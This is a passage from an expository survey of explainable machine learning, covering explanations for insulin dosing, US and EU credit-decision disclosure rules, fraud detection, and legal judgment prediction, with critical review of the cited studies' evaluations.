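In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would see this as a reason to give more insulin. It was also a reason to give more in the constrained explanation, but in the original explanation it was a reason to give less.

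The change improves the explanation only if the original misdescribed the model. If the network did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation exposed a dangerous fault and the rule concealed it. Penalties can bring the contributions closer to the model only by reducing random errors in the estimates, and they make the contributions less faithful wherever the model itself breaks a rule.

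The evaluation did not settle which of these happened. Three endocrinologists judged 40 cases, and the share of explanation items with the right feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. Because they judged by medical knowledge, this share measures expert agreement, which should rise when the rules come from medical knowledge. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had given great weight to past insulin doses and, for some types of insulin, little weight to blood sugar. The researchers took this as a sign that those methods needed improvement, but the network may really rely on past doses. A separate test that altered the network's inputs also found past doses influential.

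Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Confidence rose with each addition, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved most.

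In the ten cases with deliberately shuffled explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for the junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may be a drop in confidence, which is a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation. The result still suggests that junior clinicians pay attention to an explanation's content. They would have little chance of noticing a fault in the dosing model if the rules made its explanation look medically sound.

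## Explanations built for credit and fraud decisions

A US lender could not safely adjust its explanations the way the insulin researchers did. If its model rejects applicants for a reason that makes little financial sense, the lender still has to name that reason. It can use knowledge of lending elsewhere, such as when grouping features into reasons, choosing the comparison case, or building the model.

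### What a US lender has to disclose

The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. A false reason defeats all three purposes that Shanklin and colleagues identify for this duty. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain refusals, to show applicants where they fell short, and to let applicants correct errors in their records.

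The official interpretation of the rule, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details to the basic requirement that the reasons be accurate:

- A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any principal reason.
- It must name the real reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example given is "age of automobile".
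- It need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without saying that the period was too short.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

These rules do more to make explanations faithful than to help applicants understand them. For example, an applicant who reads "age of automobile" knows which factor mattered but not whether the car was too old or too new.

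Reasons must also come from the part of the decision that led to the refusal. If a model refuses the application, the reasons must be factors in the model. If the application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even when the officer looked at factors that the model had also scored. Some applications fall into a grey band that the model neither approves nor refuses. When an officer refuses one of those, the lender has to give reasons from both the model and the officer's review, and SHAP can supply only those from the model.

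The notice must also give specific reasons. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, that list does not count as the reasons for the refusal, and neither does a statement that the lender used a credit report. If the lender refused the applicant because the report showed overdue debts, the notice has to name the overdue debts.

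### How the US rules changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms. Under the circular, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender could not excuse noncompliance by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. A second circular, in 2023, covered the proper use of sample notice forms. The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of unrelated documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

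Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation. A lender that uses a black-box model therefore has the same duty as before, but the regulator no longer has a circular in force that explicitly applies the duty to such models.

In April 2026, the CFPB made a larger change by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending policy that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, dates the provision to 1977. A US Government Accountability Office review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists the effects test, the ban on discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes as the three areas that the new rule amends, and does not include adverse action notices.

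The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 (National Law Review, *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*), but its future is uncertain. Fair-housing groups and two companies had sued in May without asking the court to suspend it, and written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). Two more organisations filed a second suit on October 29, their lawyers announced (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The rule was still in force in early November (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

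The change limits what an accurate notice can achieve. Shanklin and colleagues note that notices mainly discourage direct discrimination, such as refusing someone because of race. Suppose many notices name length of residence, and this factor excludes one ethnic group far more often than others. Under the old rule, someone who noticed the pattern could have challenged the factor because of its effect. Regulation B does not provide for that challenge while the new rule stands, however faithful the notices are.

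### What EU law asks for

EU law requires more information about how a decision was made. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between a customer and the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

The Court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling customers how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

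The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A US notice can be just a short list of factors, with no indication of what would have changed the outcome.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act exempts those that detect financial fraud. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect on lenders before then.

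### Dividing the gap to an approved applicant

General-purpose methods leave a lender to work out which features to report as reasons and what to compare the applicant with. The grouping procedure from Wells Fargo, which Nair and co-authors designed for adverse action notices, deals with both, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Group related features into factors that the lender can name to an applicant.
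2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the reference input.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's, and average each factor's effect on the model's score over all orders, as SHAP does for single features. This version of SHAP is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, and 88% gives about 2.

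Besides making the reasons readable, grouping prevents some impossible combinations of features and reduces computation. Suppose the applicant's oldest account is three years old and the accounts in the reference profile are eight years old on average. Switching these two features separately would have the model score someone whose oldest account is three years old but whose accounts average eight years, which is impossible. Switching the whole group together avoids this, although unrealistic combinations of different groups remain possible. Grouping 23 features into eight factors also cuts the number of combinations to score from over eight million to 256, so the lender can calculate the contributions exactly.

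In a traditional scorecard, each factor earns its own points and the lender adds them up. Each factor's contribution is the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the reference on it, much as in the example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. But in a model with interactions, a factor has no score of its own, so it is harder to say which results would count as similar.

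The procedure leaves the choice of reference open. Nair and co-authors discuss several options, including the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. This profile may not resemble any real customer and can lie far above the passing standard, so the explanation could cite a weakness that many successful applicants share. The procedure would also work with a reference near the passing score, which Shanklin and colleagues favour.

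### When two factors count only together

Even with a good reference, one must still decide how to rank factors that act jointly. In the four-factor example from Shanklin and colleagues used to introduce SHAP's averaging, the joint penalty of 4 and the separate penalties of 3 and 2.5 put the applicant's score 9.5 points above the reference.

Suppose that the lender approves anyone up to 6 points above the reference. The results of correcting one factor at a time are:

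| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Named in a two-reason notice | Points above the reference after correcting it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| Heavy use of credit lines | 2 | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | Yes | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | Yes | 7.0 | Refused |

If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's use of credit lines, correcting that one entry would have led to approval. But as Shanklin and colleagues observe, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

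B-Shap would also give the two interacting factors 2 points each if either one being bad were enough to trigger the 4-point penalty, because whichever came first in an order would add all 4 points. A reader could not tell from the contributions whether fixing one factor would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not propose an alternative to the procedure. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but this supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and Regulation B does not define the term that way. The aims of helping applicants improve and correct errors are better served by naming the factors whose correction would help most, but that ranking fails in the "either" case.

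A four-reason notice would avoid the problem here by naming all four factors, but real models usually have more factors than a notice has room for. The lender could also report the interacting pair as one reason, such as "heavy use of credit with a short history", which would come first because its contribution would be 4. This works in both cases, but the applicant would still not know whether to fix one factor or both, and US rules do not require the lender to tell them.

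Finding the pairs of factors that a model combines requires running it on altered applications. A loan officer can judge whether a combined reason makes sense to a customer, but cannot find these pairs from knowledge of lending alone.

### Tests of commercial tools

Lenders can buy software that produces the reasons given in their notices. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such tools and compared them with open-source methods. In one test, they changed the features that a tool had named and measured how far the applicant's predicted risk fell. Some tools reliably identified features that had driven the refusals, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose.

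The result is encouraging because it shows that the better tools' reasons had some connection with the models' behaviour, but it does not show that any notice is faithful in every sense. A tool can score well on a test that changes several named features together even if the applicant would have gained more from correcting a feature the tool left out. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab's criteria for judging the reasons differ from the one implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure, so a tool could do well by one standard and less well by the other.

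### Scores that can move in only one direction

A lender can restrict the model to behaviour it is prepared to explain, instead of repairing explanations. A common restriction fixes the direction of a feature's effect. For instance, more missed payments can raise the predicted risk or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

A flexible model might give applicants with two missed payments 2 points of risk and those with three only 1.5, because the few people with three happened to repay. An applicant with three missed payments who had one removed as an error would then be scored as a higher risk. A faithful explanation would show this, but the higher score would be hard to defend to the applicant. With the restriction, training looks for the best-fitting curve that never falls as missed payments increase. If 90 applicants had missed two payments and 10 had missed three, a least-squares fit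 would give both groups 1.95 points.

The restriction also prevents B-Shap from showing a factor as helpful when the applicant's value is worse than the reference value, because switching to a worse value can no longer lower the score. Conditional SHAP does not guarantee this, because a feature's attribution also reflects what the feature implies about other features.

The insulin researchers put similar rules into the explanation, where they could hide a fault in the model. A direction constraint changes the model itself, so the explanation can match expert knowledge and still be faithful. But the model then can't learn an effect in the opposite direction, even if the data support one. For example, a rule that asthma must raise the risk of dying from pneumonia would have made it harder to notice how much intensive care had helped. For some lending features, such as the number of open accounts,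 the right direction may be unclear.

### A credit model built from ten smaller ones

Chen, Rudin and co-authors went further and built the groups of features into the model. They worked with data on home-equity credit lines that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition on explainable models. Their two-layer additive risk model divides 23 features into ten groups and calculates

$$r_g=\sigma\Bigl(b_g+\sum_{j\in g} w_j(x_j)\Bigr),\qquad p=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_g v_g r_g\Bigr)$$

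Here $w_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for feature $j$, and $r_g$ is the risk based on group $g$ alone. The weights $v_g$ combine the ten group risks into the probability of default, $p$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model also uses direction constraints.

For example, suppose delinquency has a risk of 0.8 and a weight of 2, use of credit lines has a risk of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5, and inquiries have a risk of 0.4 and a weight of 1. With $b=-2$, the total is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.9, which gives a 71% probability of default. A lender can see how much each group adds and then look inside the delinquency group to find which features made its risk so high.

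The groups' contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so the model has no joint effects between groups for an explanation to divide. A joint effect like the one that caused trouble for the Wells Fargo procedure could arise only between factors in the same group, where they would count as one reason. But if short histories and heavy credit use are dangerous only in combination, a model that keeps them in separate groups cannot represent this. Chen, Rudin and co-authors reported accuracy similar to that of black-box models on the FICO data, which suggests that little accuracy was lost there, but other loans may differ.

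Even with this model, the lender has to choose a reference before it can rank the reasons, as in the simple loan example.

### A fraud model that learns analysts' terms

Unlike refused borrowers, fraud analysts use explanations to decide whether to accept a transaction. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) propose JOEL, a neural network that labels suspicious patterns with the terms analysts use. JOEL is close to a concept bottleneck model, with concepts such as "suspicious email", and is trained to reduce errors in the concepts and the fraud decision at the same time.

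Analysts had not labelled enough transactions to train such a network, but the online retailer that supplied the data already had a system of hand-written fraud rules. Balayan and colleagues made 300 links between these rules and concepts, with domain specialists supervising. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week maps to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Software could then label 9.3 million transactions. Three fraud analysts separately labelled 1,561 transactions by hand. The researchers used 1,000 of these for further training and model selection, and kept 561 for testing.

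The table shows how well the network's scores identified some of the 12 concepts. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The first column comes from later transactions with automatic labels, and the other two from the 561 that analysts had labelled:

| Concept | Automatic labels | Analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
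| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Balayan and colleagues conclude that the network can generalise its explanations from the automatic labels and that training on the analysts' labels improves them by 13.57%. The second column does not support the first claim, because the average of 0.54 is barely better than chance and six of the 12 concepts were below 0.5. The network had learned to reproduce the retailer's rules, which evidently did not capture what the analysts meant by the same words. The 13.57% improvement is the relative increase from 0.539 to 0.613.

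Four concepts still scored below 0.5 after the further training. Three of them were the reassuring ones: "all details match", "good customer history" and "nothing suspicious". Few of the old rules described legitimate behaviour, so the network had little to learn these concepts from. An analyst who relied on these labels to clear a transaction could be misled.

The analysts' labels are also imperfect. The three analysts were only 60% to 64% accurate in a preliminary check. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and suggest keeping only the feedback on which several analysts agree.

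The chosen network caught 22.8% of frauds when the researchers let it wrongly flag 3% of legitimate transactions. In the test data, 1.5% of transactions were fraudulent, so at that rate the network would catch about 34 of the 150 frauds in 10,000 transactions and wrongly flag about 296 legitimate ones. The 22.8% is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers picked this network as the best of 71 on the same test data. Networks that predicted fraud and concepts side by side generally caught fewer frauds, at most 20.0%, though some predicted the concepts better.

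JOEL's decision passes through the layer that produces the concepts, so its explanations are more likely to be faithful than those from a side-by-side design. But a concept's score can contain information beyond the concept itself, as in the melanoma models. The layer had 32 units, while the reported results cover 12 concepts, so some of the information that reached the decision may not have corresponded to any named concept. Balayan and colleagues caution that explaining a decision with concepts does not mean the network uses the concepts' meaning. They left the effect on analysts' decisions for future work, and the later trials with fraud analysts tested feature attributions rather than concepts.

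### Giving the knowledge to the reader

Dikmen and Burns tried showing domain knowledge alongside the model's output so that readers could check the model against it. To find what ordinary explanations leave out, they used a method from engineering psychology that maps the purposes, constraints and relationships in a line of work.

In the first experiment, 100 people answered questions online about an AI system for credit approval. Adding domain knowledge to the explanations improved some of their perceptions of the system, but the effects depended on the context. Favourable perceptions are weak evidence that explanations help, because the fraud analysts also felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions.

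In the second experiment, sixty participants made investment decisions with the help of an AI assistant. Some could consult domain knowledge on a separate display, some received it through the assistant, and the rest had none. Those with access to the knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and performed better on the task, but their opinions of the AI changed little.

This is one of the few results in which added knowledge reduced overreliance, plausibly because it gave people reasons to disagree with the assistant. The result provides little evidence about faithfulness, since people can use facts about investing to recognize a bad recommendation without learning how the model reached it. The knowledge may also have helped people invest better regardless of the assistant. Professional investors and loan officers would probably gain less because they already know much of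 what the displays would show them.

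## Explanations built on legal reasoning

A legal reason has to show that the outcome follows from the facts and the law, while an attribution only shows what influenced a prediction. A US lender can meet its duty to explain a refusal by naming "age of automobile", but a judge could not justify a judgment with a reason like that. Suppose a model predicts that an appeal will fail because it comes from a court whose rulings higher courts rarely overturn. "Name of the court" is a faithful explanation of the prediction, but it is not a legal reason to dismiss the appeal.

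A lawyer advising a client on whether to appeal might still find that explanation useful, but a judge could not use it. Conversely, a prediction can come with a sound legal argument for dismissal that had nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

### Misleading cues in human rights cases

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied networks that predict whether the court will find a violation from its written statement of the facts. In one widely used dataset, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the cases without a violation and 17% of those with one. The court had rejected most of the cases labelled "no violation" on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline. The facts sections of these rejected cases open with a standard sentence naming the applicant's lawyer, which the court puts in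 a different section for other cases.

The networks relied on such cues. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction. Deleting the paragraph numbers, which also differed between the two groups, lowered one network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) by nearly 30 points to 51.

They looked for further cues and removed them in three steps:

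1. Train a small decision tree to predict the outcome from single words, record the words it uses, delete them from the data and train another tree. Repeat this several times.
2. Ask a lawyer who specialises in the court which of the recorded words could play no part in legal reasoning. Add the length of the text and the country that the applicant is suing, which predict the outcome but should not decide it.
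3. Train the main network alongside helper networks that try to recover each cue from the main network's internal representation of the case. Penalise the main network when they succeed.

The main network therefore learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{outcome}}-\sum_k\lambda_k L_k$$

where $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is its own prediction error, $L_k$ is the helper's error in recovering cue $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that cue matters.

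To compare the networks with lawyers, Santosh and colleagues ranked the paragraphs of each case with Integrated Gradients. If a lawyer had marked eight paragraphs as relevant, they took the network's top eight and counted how many the lawyer had also marked. The table gives the average percentage:

| What the network predicts | Random ranking | Ordinary network | Network trained to ignore the cues |
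|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (validation cases) | 38.67 | 39.04 | 44.42 |
| Any violation (test cases) | 28.22 | 29.73 | 34.48 |
| Articles the applicant says the state violated | 36.65 | 39.07 | 44.84 |
| Articles the court found violated | 36.65 | 40.10 | 45.95 |
| The same, when told what the applicant alleged | 36.65 | 41.36 | 44.91 |

The ordinary network scored barely above a random ranking, and the improved one scored six to nine points above random. Each score has a standard error of about three to five points. The improvement over a network that had lost only the paragraph numbers was significant in three of the five rows. The improved network lost little accuracy, with F1 scores within two points of the ordinary network's.

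For the first two rows, the lawyer who picked out the misleading words also marked the relevant paragraphs, so some of the gain there may reflect that one person's views. The marks for the other rows came from an earlier dataset. The scores measure agreement with experts, not faithfulness. The gain is still more meaningful than the insulin model's, because the researchers changed the model and kept the explanation method the same. They suspect the network still relies on other misleading cues that their procedure did not find.

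### Lawyers who mark different facts

A network can't match all the lawyers if they disagree with each other. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to read 40 cases, predict whether the court would find each alleged violation, and mark the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-article pairs, their agreement averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

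The models' agreement with either lawyer was only about 0.09 to 0.12, though the fair comparison is with 0.24 rather than 1. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their F1 score from about 75 to about 81 but hardly changed how closely their focus matched the lawyers'.

Some of the disagreement came from the task. The lawyers agreed less when the court's database had left out the allegation in question (0.09, against 0.28 otherwise) and in cases about the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts. Surprisingly, they agreed more when they predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). Xu and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. Highlighted text shows which facts a lawyer considered important, but not which side the lawyer thought they favoured or why.

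*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested rationales for both faithfulness and legal value. One method, MaRC, searches for passages that are enough for the model's prediction (sufficiency) and whose removal changes it (comprehensiveness). It scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. Higher is better on the versions of both measures used here. A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven of the ten, the expert judged that MaRC's passages neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one. The expert reached the same judgment in nine cases for a second method, ISR.

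Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". If the model responds to such fragments, the rationales are faithful and the model has no legal basis for its predictions. But the extraction methods may also have split meaningful sentences. ISR could return spans as short as five tokens (words or parts of words), while a second expert who marked the same cases by hand usually chose whole paragraphs. The high faithfulness scores can't show which explanation is right, because MaRC optimises for the same two properties that the scores measure. When the researchers instead removed the passages and retrained the model, neither method outperformed the other.

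### Explanations from factors and earlier cases

Researchers in AI and law built systems that reason from earlier cases long before LIME and SHAP. Rissland and Ashley's HYPO and its successor CATO, by Aleven and Ashley, compare cases by legally relevant features. These features, called factors in CATO, each favour one side.

Suppose a company sues a former employee for using a trade secret, and a system knows two earlier cases:

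| | Factors for the company | Factors for the employee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | It took security measures; the employee knew the information was secret | Others could work out the secret from the product | Company |
| Precedent 2 | It took security measures | Others could work out the secret from the product; the company had told outsiders | Employee |
| New case | It took security measures; the employee knew the information was secret; the employee took documents | Others could work out the secret from the product | ? |

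The philosopher Jeff Horty analysed when a precedent decides a new case. The new case must be at least as strong for the side that won:

$$P_{\text{win}}\subseteq N_{\text{win}}\quad\text{and}\quad N_{\text{lose}}\subseteq P_{\text{lose}}$$

$P$ contains the factors in the precedent and $N$ those in the new case. Each is divided into factors that favour the side that won the precedent and factors that favour the side that lost it. The new case contains both factors that favoured the company in Precedent 1, and no additional factor favours the employee, so the company should win. The employee can cite Precedent 2, but the company can reply that in the new case it told no outsiders and the employee knew the information was secret.

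If the company had told outsiders in the new case too, neither precedent would decide it. In Precedent 1 the company had not told outsiders, and in Precedent 2 the employee did not know the information was secret. The system could give the arguments for each side, but somebody would have to choose between them.

Unlike highlighted text, this explanation states which side each fact favours and connects it to a past court decision. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson express CATO's moves as rules that hold unless someone has a valid objection, such as a relevant difference between the cases. They then extend the rules to HYPO's dimensions, which allow for degree, so that telling two outsiders is less damaging than telling two thousand. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) discusses two real precedents. One factor in *Yokana* supports a presumption against the plaintiff, but the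 plaintiff in *American Precision* won despite that factor because another was also present.

When such a system decides a case itself, the argument describes its actual computation, but someone still has to establish the factors from the evidence. If a neural network processes the documents and outputs that the employee "knew the information was secret", that output may depend on something other than evidence of the employee's knowledge, just as a concept score in a medical model may depend on something other than the concept.

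### Using precedents to explain another model

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (2022), Prakken and Ratsma use past cases to explain the output of a separate machine-learning model. They treat the model's input data as cases and build an argument from the similarities and differences between them. Law inspired the method, which also suits decisions about loans or hiring if there are two possible outcomes and the data fit the format of factors or dimensions. They tested the method on three datasets.

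A good legal argument for a separate model's prediction is not necessarily a faithful explanation of it. Suppose a network predicts that the company will win the new trade secret case only because the case is before a court that usually sides with employers. The system can still cite Precedent 1 in support of the prediction. A lawyer would accept the argument, but it does not describe how the network reached its prediction. If the same facts were before another court, the network's prediction would change while the argument stayed the same.

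A developer could test for this by changing the court and the legal factors separately and rerunning the network each time. The developer could also count how often the network's outputs conflict with outcomes that the precedents require. Many conflicts would show that the network is not following the precedents, but finding none would not prove that it is, because it might use a shortcut that gives the same answers on the cases tested.

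*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a logical model of factor-based reasoning and suggests using it to reproduce and analyse opaque predictors. The model's explanations can show why a case had one outcome rather than another. But the reproduction would be separate from the original predictor, so its explanations would describe that predictor only where the two behave alike.

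### Testing whether a model has learned a legal rule

If the rule behind the outcomes is known, an experimenter can check directly whether a model has learned it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, generated artificial cases from known rules and trained neural networks on them. They then tested each network on cases in which every legal condition but one was met, so the outcome depended only on the remaining one.

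Later work builds on a 1993 experiment in which Trevor Bench-Capon trained neural networks to decide who qualified for an invented welfare benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions. The networks were more than 98% accurate but had not properly learned two of the conditions, one about age and sex and the other about distance from the hospital. Rejected applicants in the data failed about four conditions on average, so a network could classify 98.95% of cases correctly by checking only four of the six.

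Steging and colleagues also used a real rule from Dutch tort law. A person must pay for damage if all of these conditions hold:

- the person's act caused the damage;
- the act was unlawful;
- the act is imputable to the person, for example because the person was at fault;
- there was damage;
- if the act broke a statute, that statute was meant to prevent this kind of damage.

The rule has ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The person has to pay in 112 of them. Every condition except imputability holds in only 16 cases, so a network that ignores only imputability is wrong in just those 16. Its accuracy would be 98.4% on the full set and about 99.1% on a test set in which half the people have to pay. Steging and colleagues found networks with about 99% accuracy that had not properly learned this condition.

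A high score can be misleading even on the special test for imputability. The test consists of the 112 cases in which the person has to pay and the 16 in which only imputability is missing. A network that ignores imputability gets all 16 of those cases wrong but still scores 87.5%.

An explanation of a single decision could easily fail to reveal this flaw. If a network's decision is that someone must pay, a faithful explanation might cite causation, an unlawful act and damage. A reader could assume that the network had also checked whether the person was at fault and found nothing in their favour.

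Steging and colleagues show that developers can use the test results to design better training data. In the welfare example, they can include rejected applicants who fail exactly one condition, so that every condition matters. In the 1993 experiment, changing the training data helped the networks learn the conditions better, though not perfectly. The method requires a rule that experts can write out in full. Nobody has a formula that generates the correct outcomes for a court that weighs competing rights.

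### Recidivism scores that people can read

The dispute over what COMPAS uses was hard to settle because its formula is secret. CORELS, a method from Angelino, Rudin and co-authors, produces risk models that anyone can check. It searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

and proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better. On the Broward County data, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

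1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A 22-year-old with two recorded offences can see that the second rule applies to him. If one of those offences was recorded in error, he can also show that correcting it would change the prediction, which the prisoner with the faulty COMPAS form could not do.

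Later models give probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* compared interpretable and black-box models on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as the black boxes, and better than COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, two scores that US courts use. Models trained in one state did not transfer well to the other, so the paper recommends training separate models for each place and updating them over time.

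These models give faithful explanations, but those explanations don't necessarily justify a decision. "He is male and 19" is exactly why the rule list predicts an arrest, but a judge may well be unable to treat it as a sufficient reason to keep someone in jail. Because the list is readable, the defence can see the reason and challenge it.

### Written reasons for predicted judgments

Language models can write reasons that look like a judge's. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced PredEx, a collection of 15,222 Indian court cases in which law students had marked the passages of each judgment that contained the judge's main reasoning. The researchers asked language models to predict whether an appeal had succeeded and to explain the prediction. A legal expert then rated the explanations for 50 cases on a scale of 1 to 5.

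When the models had to predict and explain together, they were right only 50% to 52% of the time on a test set where half the appeals had succeeded. Their explanations' average ratings ranged from 2.24 to 3.06, and the best-rated model, Llama-2-7B, predicted no better than chance. A version trained on PredEx averaged 2.84, and only one of its 50 explanations received the top rating, reserved for explanations that might be better than the expert's. The paper nevertheless says that this version's explanations surpassed those of legal professionals.

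*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) limited the input to material available before a judgment. Three legal experts rated 25 explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo for clarity and for "linking", meaning how well the reasons supported the predicted outcome. When the model received only the facts of the case, the average ratings were 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for linking. They rose to 3.73 and 4.27 when it also received the statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments, along with an instruction to think step by step.

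*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports the highest ratings, for a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. The system extracts what the appellant wants and lists the legal questions that each court decided, with the outcome and reasons. It then summarises the ruling of the court hearing the appeal and predicts success if that ruling grants any part of what the appellant wanted. Finally, a language model writes an explanation under headings such as facts, legal issues, applicable law and reasoning.

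Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models:

| Model | Correct outcomes on PredEx | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

Vichara's input includes the ruling, so its accuracy measures how well it reads a judgment, not how well it could forecast one. The explanations can also draw on the court's own reasons, which probably helps their ratings. Mistral-7B had the lowest accuracy, but its explanations had the second-highest ratings, so convincing explanations again did not indicate correct outcomes.

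None of the three evaluations tests faithfulness. "Linking" comes closest, but a lawyer can judge whether reasons support an outcome without knowing whether those reasons produced it. In Vichara, the language model receives the predicted outcome before it writes the explanation, so it can easily produce a strong link even if the prediction is wrong. This is a concern because a misleading explanation was enough to make law students trust a bad bail model.

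A simple test would be to change a fact or finding that an explanation cites, rerun the whole system and see whether the prediction changes. Nair and Anish instead removed whole stages of their system. Without the list of decided questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a smaller set of 56 cases fell from 80.4% to 71.7%, and the average rating for linking fell from 4.96 to 4.10. The list as a whole therefore improves the predictions, but the experiment does not show whether any particular prediction depended on the reasons in its explanation.
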